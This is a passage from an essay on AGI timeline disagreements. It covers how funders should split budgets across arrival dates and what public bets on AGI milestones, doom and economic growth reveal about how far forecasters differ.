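The best split is reached when moving a dollar either way gains nothing. This happens when p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), or x = p, so the share of the budget for early arrival should equal its probability. If one funder gives early arrival a 45% chance and another gives it 55%, they would disagree about only a tenth of their budgets, although two people with those same probabilities would choose opposite careers if leverage were equal.

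The result extends to any number of arrival dates. A funder dividing a budget across them should spend in proportion to the probability density at each date, so two funders' spending plans overlap exactly as much as their distributions do. A and B would agree on how to spend 49% of the money. Kokotajlo and Ord would agree on about 68%, based on their early 2026 curves. Overlap is the right measure for this decision, though it is a poor guide to most single choices. The calculation assumes that work aimed at one date is useless if AGI arrives on another. Much work would help whenever AGI arrived, so funders probably agree on a larger share of the budget than the overlap indicates.

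Small donors are more like individuals, because they can barely change how the whole field divides its money. Under the same assumptions, A would want 72% of all spending to go to preparing for arrival by the end of 2035, and B would want 21%. If the field spends half its money that way, A should fund preparation for early arrival and B should fund preparation for later arrival. If it spends 10%, both should fund preparation for early arrival, and if it spends 80%, both should fund preparation for later arrival. Ord's suspicion that the field is betting on early arrival is therefore important to his advice, but he admits that nobody can easily see the full portfolio.

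A community can divide its people in a similar way. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very early arrival, and high-school students on later dates, even if they all agree about the probabilities. Cotton-Barratt (2017) also argued in a talk for spreading resources over several AI scenarios. People who agree about timelines can therefore sensibly divide the work by making opposite plans.

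Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest funders, has one team that plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, described this in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* in September 2026. The organization was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025, partly because Oehlsen and many experts had come to expect transformative AI sooner. She wrote that most of this work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive.

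Funders also have to decide how fast to spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modeled this and tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%. A funder who favored 5% and one who favored 35% would disagree sevenfold about the right rate, but both would have wanted total spending to rise in 2022.

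## What do bets reveal about the size of the disagreement?

Whenever two people give different probabilities for the same event, there is a bet that both expect to profit from. Forecasters A and B, whose medians are 5 and 20 years away, give AGI a 72% and a 21% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. A contract that pays one dollar if AGI arrives by then is worth 72 cents to A and 21 cents to B, so both would be happy for A to buy it from B at any price in between.

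At a price of 50 cents, A expects a profit of 22 cents and B expects 29 cents. The total, 51 cents, is the gap between their probabilities. It is the same at any price, because a higher price only moves expected profit from A to B. Since A and B's distributions overlap by 0.49, no one-dollar contract on the arrival date could offer them a larger total.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

A bettor with a whole timeline distribution can bet on more than one deadline. Suppose B offers A odds on every possible arrival date, based on B's own probabilities. If B gives a period a 5% probability, a dollar bet on it returns $20 if AGI arrives then. To maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, A should bet all of it, divided among the dates in proportion to A's own probabilities, much as the funder in the last section divided a budget. When AGI arrives at date t, A's wealth is multiplied by f(t)/g(t),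 A's probability density at t divided by B's.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the expected log of that factor if A's distribution is right:

D(A‖B) = ∫ f(t) ln( f(t)/g(t) ) dt.

For two lognormals with the same log-spread σ, this reduces to (ln of the ratio of medians)² / (2σ²). For A and B it is 1.386²/2, or about 0.96 nats, the unit for natural logs. A therefore expects to multiply the money by about e^0.96, or 2.6, as a geometric average, and B expects to do equally well by betting at A's odds. If they bet only on the 2035 deadline, each expects only about 0.6 nats, or a 1.8-fold gain.

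This measure gives a lot of weight to dates that one forecaster thinks possible and the other almost rules out. The narrow and wide forecasters who both said "ten years" have an overlap of 0.52, close to A and B's. But the wide forecaster, betting at the narrow one's odds, expects a gain of 2.9 nats, or 18-fold. More than half of those nats come from the first three years. The wide forecaster gives a 6% chance of arrival within one year and the narrow one about two in a million, so a winning one-dollar bet at the narrow forecaster's odds would return almost half a million dollars.

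The narrow forecaster expects to gain only 0.65 nats by betting at the odds of the wide forecaster, who doesn't consider any date nearly impossible.

If one forecaster assigns zero probability to an outcome the other thinks possible, the divergence is infinite. Some AI researchers in the 2023 survey answered 0% for ten years ahead. If they meant that literally, they should sell the one-dollar contract for a tenth of a cent. Most of them probably meant "very unlikely", and the divergence is hard to apply to real forecasts because it depends so much on how people round small numbers.

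### Grilo's offer

*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) offered a bet to people with much shorter timelines than the median expert. If a question about superintelligent AI on the forecasting site Metaculus resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028, Grilo would pay them $10,000, adjusted for inflation. If not, they would pay him the same amount in January 2029. To qualify, the AI must do everything humans could do in 2021, including physical sports and cooking, as well as the best humans could.

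Readers raised several objections. Many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to be a disaster. One of them pointed out that someone betting on an early date would either win but be dead, or survive and have to pay. Even without a disaster, money may be less useful once superintelligence exists, because people will already have made most of the decisions a donor hoped to influence. Grilo might also be unable to pay.

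Another reader worried about the wording of the Metaculus question, which asks how long it takes to get from "weak AGI" to superintelligence. A dispute about weak AGI could prevent the question from resolving even after superintelligence had arrived. Grilo answered that nobody would pay in that case, which makes the bet less valuable to both sides, though raising the stakes could offset this.

Grilo responded to the worry about payment by suggesting that the two sides choose a later date. For example, if the early bettor thinks superintelligence is 60% likely by that date and that Grilo would pay with 80% probability if it arrives, and the early bettor would certainly pay after losing, the early bettor's expected profit is 0.6 × 80% − 0.4 × 100%, or 8% of the stake. Grilo conceded that no date would help someone pessimistic enough about being paid.

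At even odds, B won't bet against AGI arriving by any date later than the end of 2046, B's median. A puts the odds of AGI by then at 11 to 1 in favor, so A expects to gain from the bet as long as a dollar won after AGI is worth more than an eleventh of a dollar lost without it.

Grilo had also approached some prominent people who worry about AI, without success, and thought the most likely explanation was that they didn't really believe in short timelines. I don't think the evidence supports that. Only someone whose median for superintelligence was before the end of 2028 should have accepted the original terms, and in February 2025 even Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028.

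### When no price suits both

Changing the odds instead of the date leads to a similar limit. Let *v* be the value to A of a dollar won after AGI, relative to a dollar without AGI, allowing for the chance that B never pays. Suppose A and B settle up only when the result is known. If the price of the one-dollar contract is *q*, A gains 1 − q when AGI arrives in time and loses q otherwise. With p as A's probability, A should accept if

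v · p · (1 − q) > (1 − p) · q, or q/(1 − q) < v · p/(1 − p).

A therefore bets as if the odds of AGI were only *v* times what A believes. B, who in this example values all dollars equally, still wants at least 21 cents.

| Value to A of a dollar after AGI | Most A will pay | Prices that suit both |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 72 cents | 21 to 72 cents |
| $0.50 | 56 cents | 21 to 56 cents |
| $0.20 | 34 cents | 21 to 34 cents |
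| $0.05 | 11 cents | none |

A's odds for 2035 are 9.6 times B's, so once *v* falls to 1/9.6, or about a tenth, no price for a bet on 2035 is acceptable to both. Their probabilities still differ by 51 percentage points, so a refusal to bet is not evidence that two people agree.

If B also placed less value on dollars after AGI, B would mind losing them less and would accept a lower price. If *v* were the same for both, there would always be a price that suited both. In practice, people who expect AGI late probably also tend to expect smaller changes from it, so they have less reason to discount the money.

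People can also ignore a bet for reasons unrelated to their probabilities. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe how the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet about AGI and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Musk didn't answer, but it would be rash to infer his forecast from that.

### Paying the pessimist first

Bettors can get around the problem by having the optimist pay at once and the pessimist repay later if the world survives. The economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030 (Caplan 2017).

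Such a bet is also a loan to the pessimist. Doubling the money in thirteen years is a return of 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan considered it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere should do so, however likely doom is, because that debt would also go unpaid if the world ended. Yudkowsky commented that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He half-jokingly wanted Caplan's record on the side of survival, because Caplan had won all his bets and Yudkowsky had lost two large ones in 2016.

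Gregory Colbourn, who expected AGI within five years and put the chance of doom after it at about 90%, accepted much worse terms. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any heir is alive at the end of 2027 (Grilo, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, 2024). That is an interest rate of about 21% a year above inflation.

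Commenters told Colbourn that an ordinary loan would be cheaper. He replied that he couldn't get one from a bank and that he mainly wanted to signal how seriously he took the danger. He has since made a similar bet with Caplan. According to *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the start of 2030.

These bets measure timelines poorly because they depend on whether AI kills everyone as well as on when AGI arrives. Someone who was sure of AGI by 2027 but expected it to go well should take Caplan's side.

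### Bets on milestones before AGI

Other bettors have chosen events that should happen while money still matters. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones, including high scores on tests of mathematics and programming, a billion-dollar training run and a robot that can reliably wash dishes and put them away. They offered to bet that no more than one would happen by January 2026, at even odds, or by January 2030, at three to one in their favour. Two people accepted, one for each date.

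Matthew Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu that December, before either deadline. Barnett concluded that most of the milestones had been poor choices. When he finally read the mathematics test, for example, he estimated that about 80% of its problems needed only routine calculation. His median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047, still far later than the dates that had prompted the bet.

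Besiroglu took the early side in his next bet, staking $250 in March 2025 against $750 from the mathematician Daniel Litt that by 2030 AI would be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Litt conceded in August 2026. AI hadn't yet met the terms, but he expected it to very soon. He had assumed that an AI able to write one such paper could write any of them, and found that the models' great strengths in some areas made up for skills they still lacked.

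A longer-running bet concerns the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human in conversation. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets the rules between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks a computer will pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stakes at $20,000. In September 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

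The bet closest to AGI itself is between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, which both agree would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Brundage risks $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, but the two have also promised to give those sums to charity whoever wins, so the result affects only the choice of charity.

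### Bets on economic growth

The largest stakes are on economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an August agreement in which Will MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Measuring from the peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics later include others.

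The terms don't mention AGI, and the two sides need not disagree about when it will come. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. But they expect growth of perhaps 4–5% a year because they think the economy will respond slowly.

Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that also covers disasters. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wins if world output at least quadruples or falls by at least half from its 2024 level by the end of 2044. Caplan will judge who wins.

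The side expecting faster or larger change should take a bet if it thinks its chance of winning is above the figure in the break-even column below, assuming it values all dollars equally.

| Expecting more change | Expecting less | Event | Stakes | Break-even | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomás B. | Barnett and Besiroglu | Two of seven milestones by January 2026 | $500 to $500 | 50% | Conceded in 2023 |
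| Nathan Helm-Burger | Barnett and Besiroglu | The same by January 2030 | $1,500 to $500 | 75% | Conceded in 2023 |
| Besiroglu | Litt | Top-journal mathematics by 2030 | $250 to $750 | 25% | Conceded in August 2026 |
| Brundage | Marcus | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 to $2,000 | 91% | Not yet due |
| MacAskill and others | Moll and Ho | 15% growth by the end of 2033 | $60,000 to $240,000 | 20% | Not yet due |
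| Karnofsky | Caplan | World output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | $1,000 to $5,000 | 17% | Not yet due |

The odds of a bet imply a probability that lies between the two sides' own estimates, but they don't show how far apart those estimates are. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet when he made it, but at three to one he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average. He must have given the milestones a probability between 50% and 75%, while Helm-Burger must have given them more than 75%. Their probabilities could have differed by almost 50 points or by almost nothing. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds of their bet.

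The size of the stakes is also a poor measure of how much the bettors disagree. To maximize expected log wealth, A should bet 44% of A's wealth at even odds that AGI will arrive by the end of 2035, and B should bet 58% of B's wealth that it won't. Most of the public bets are for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and take years to settle. Even the $300,000 bet has no escrow and relies on the bettors' reputations.
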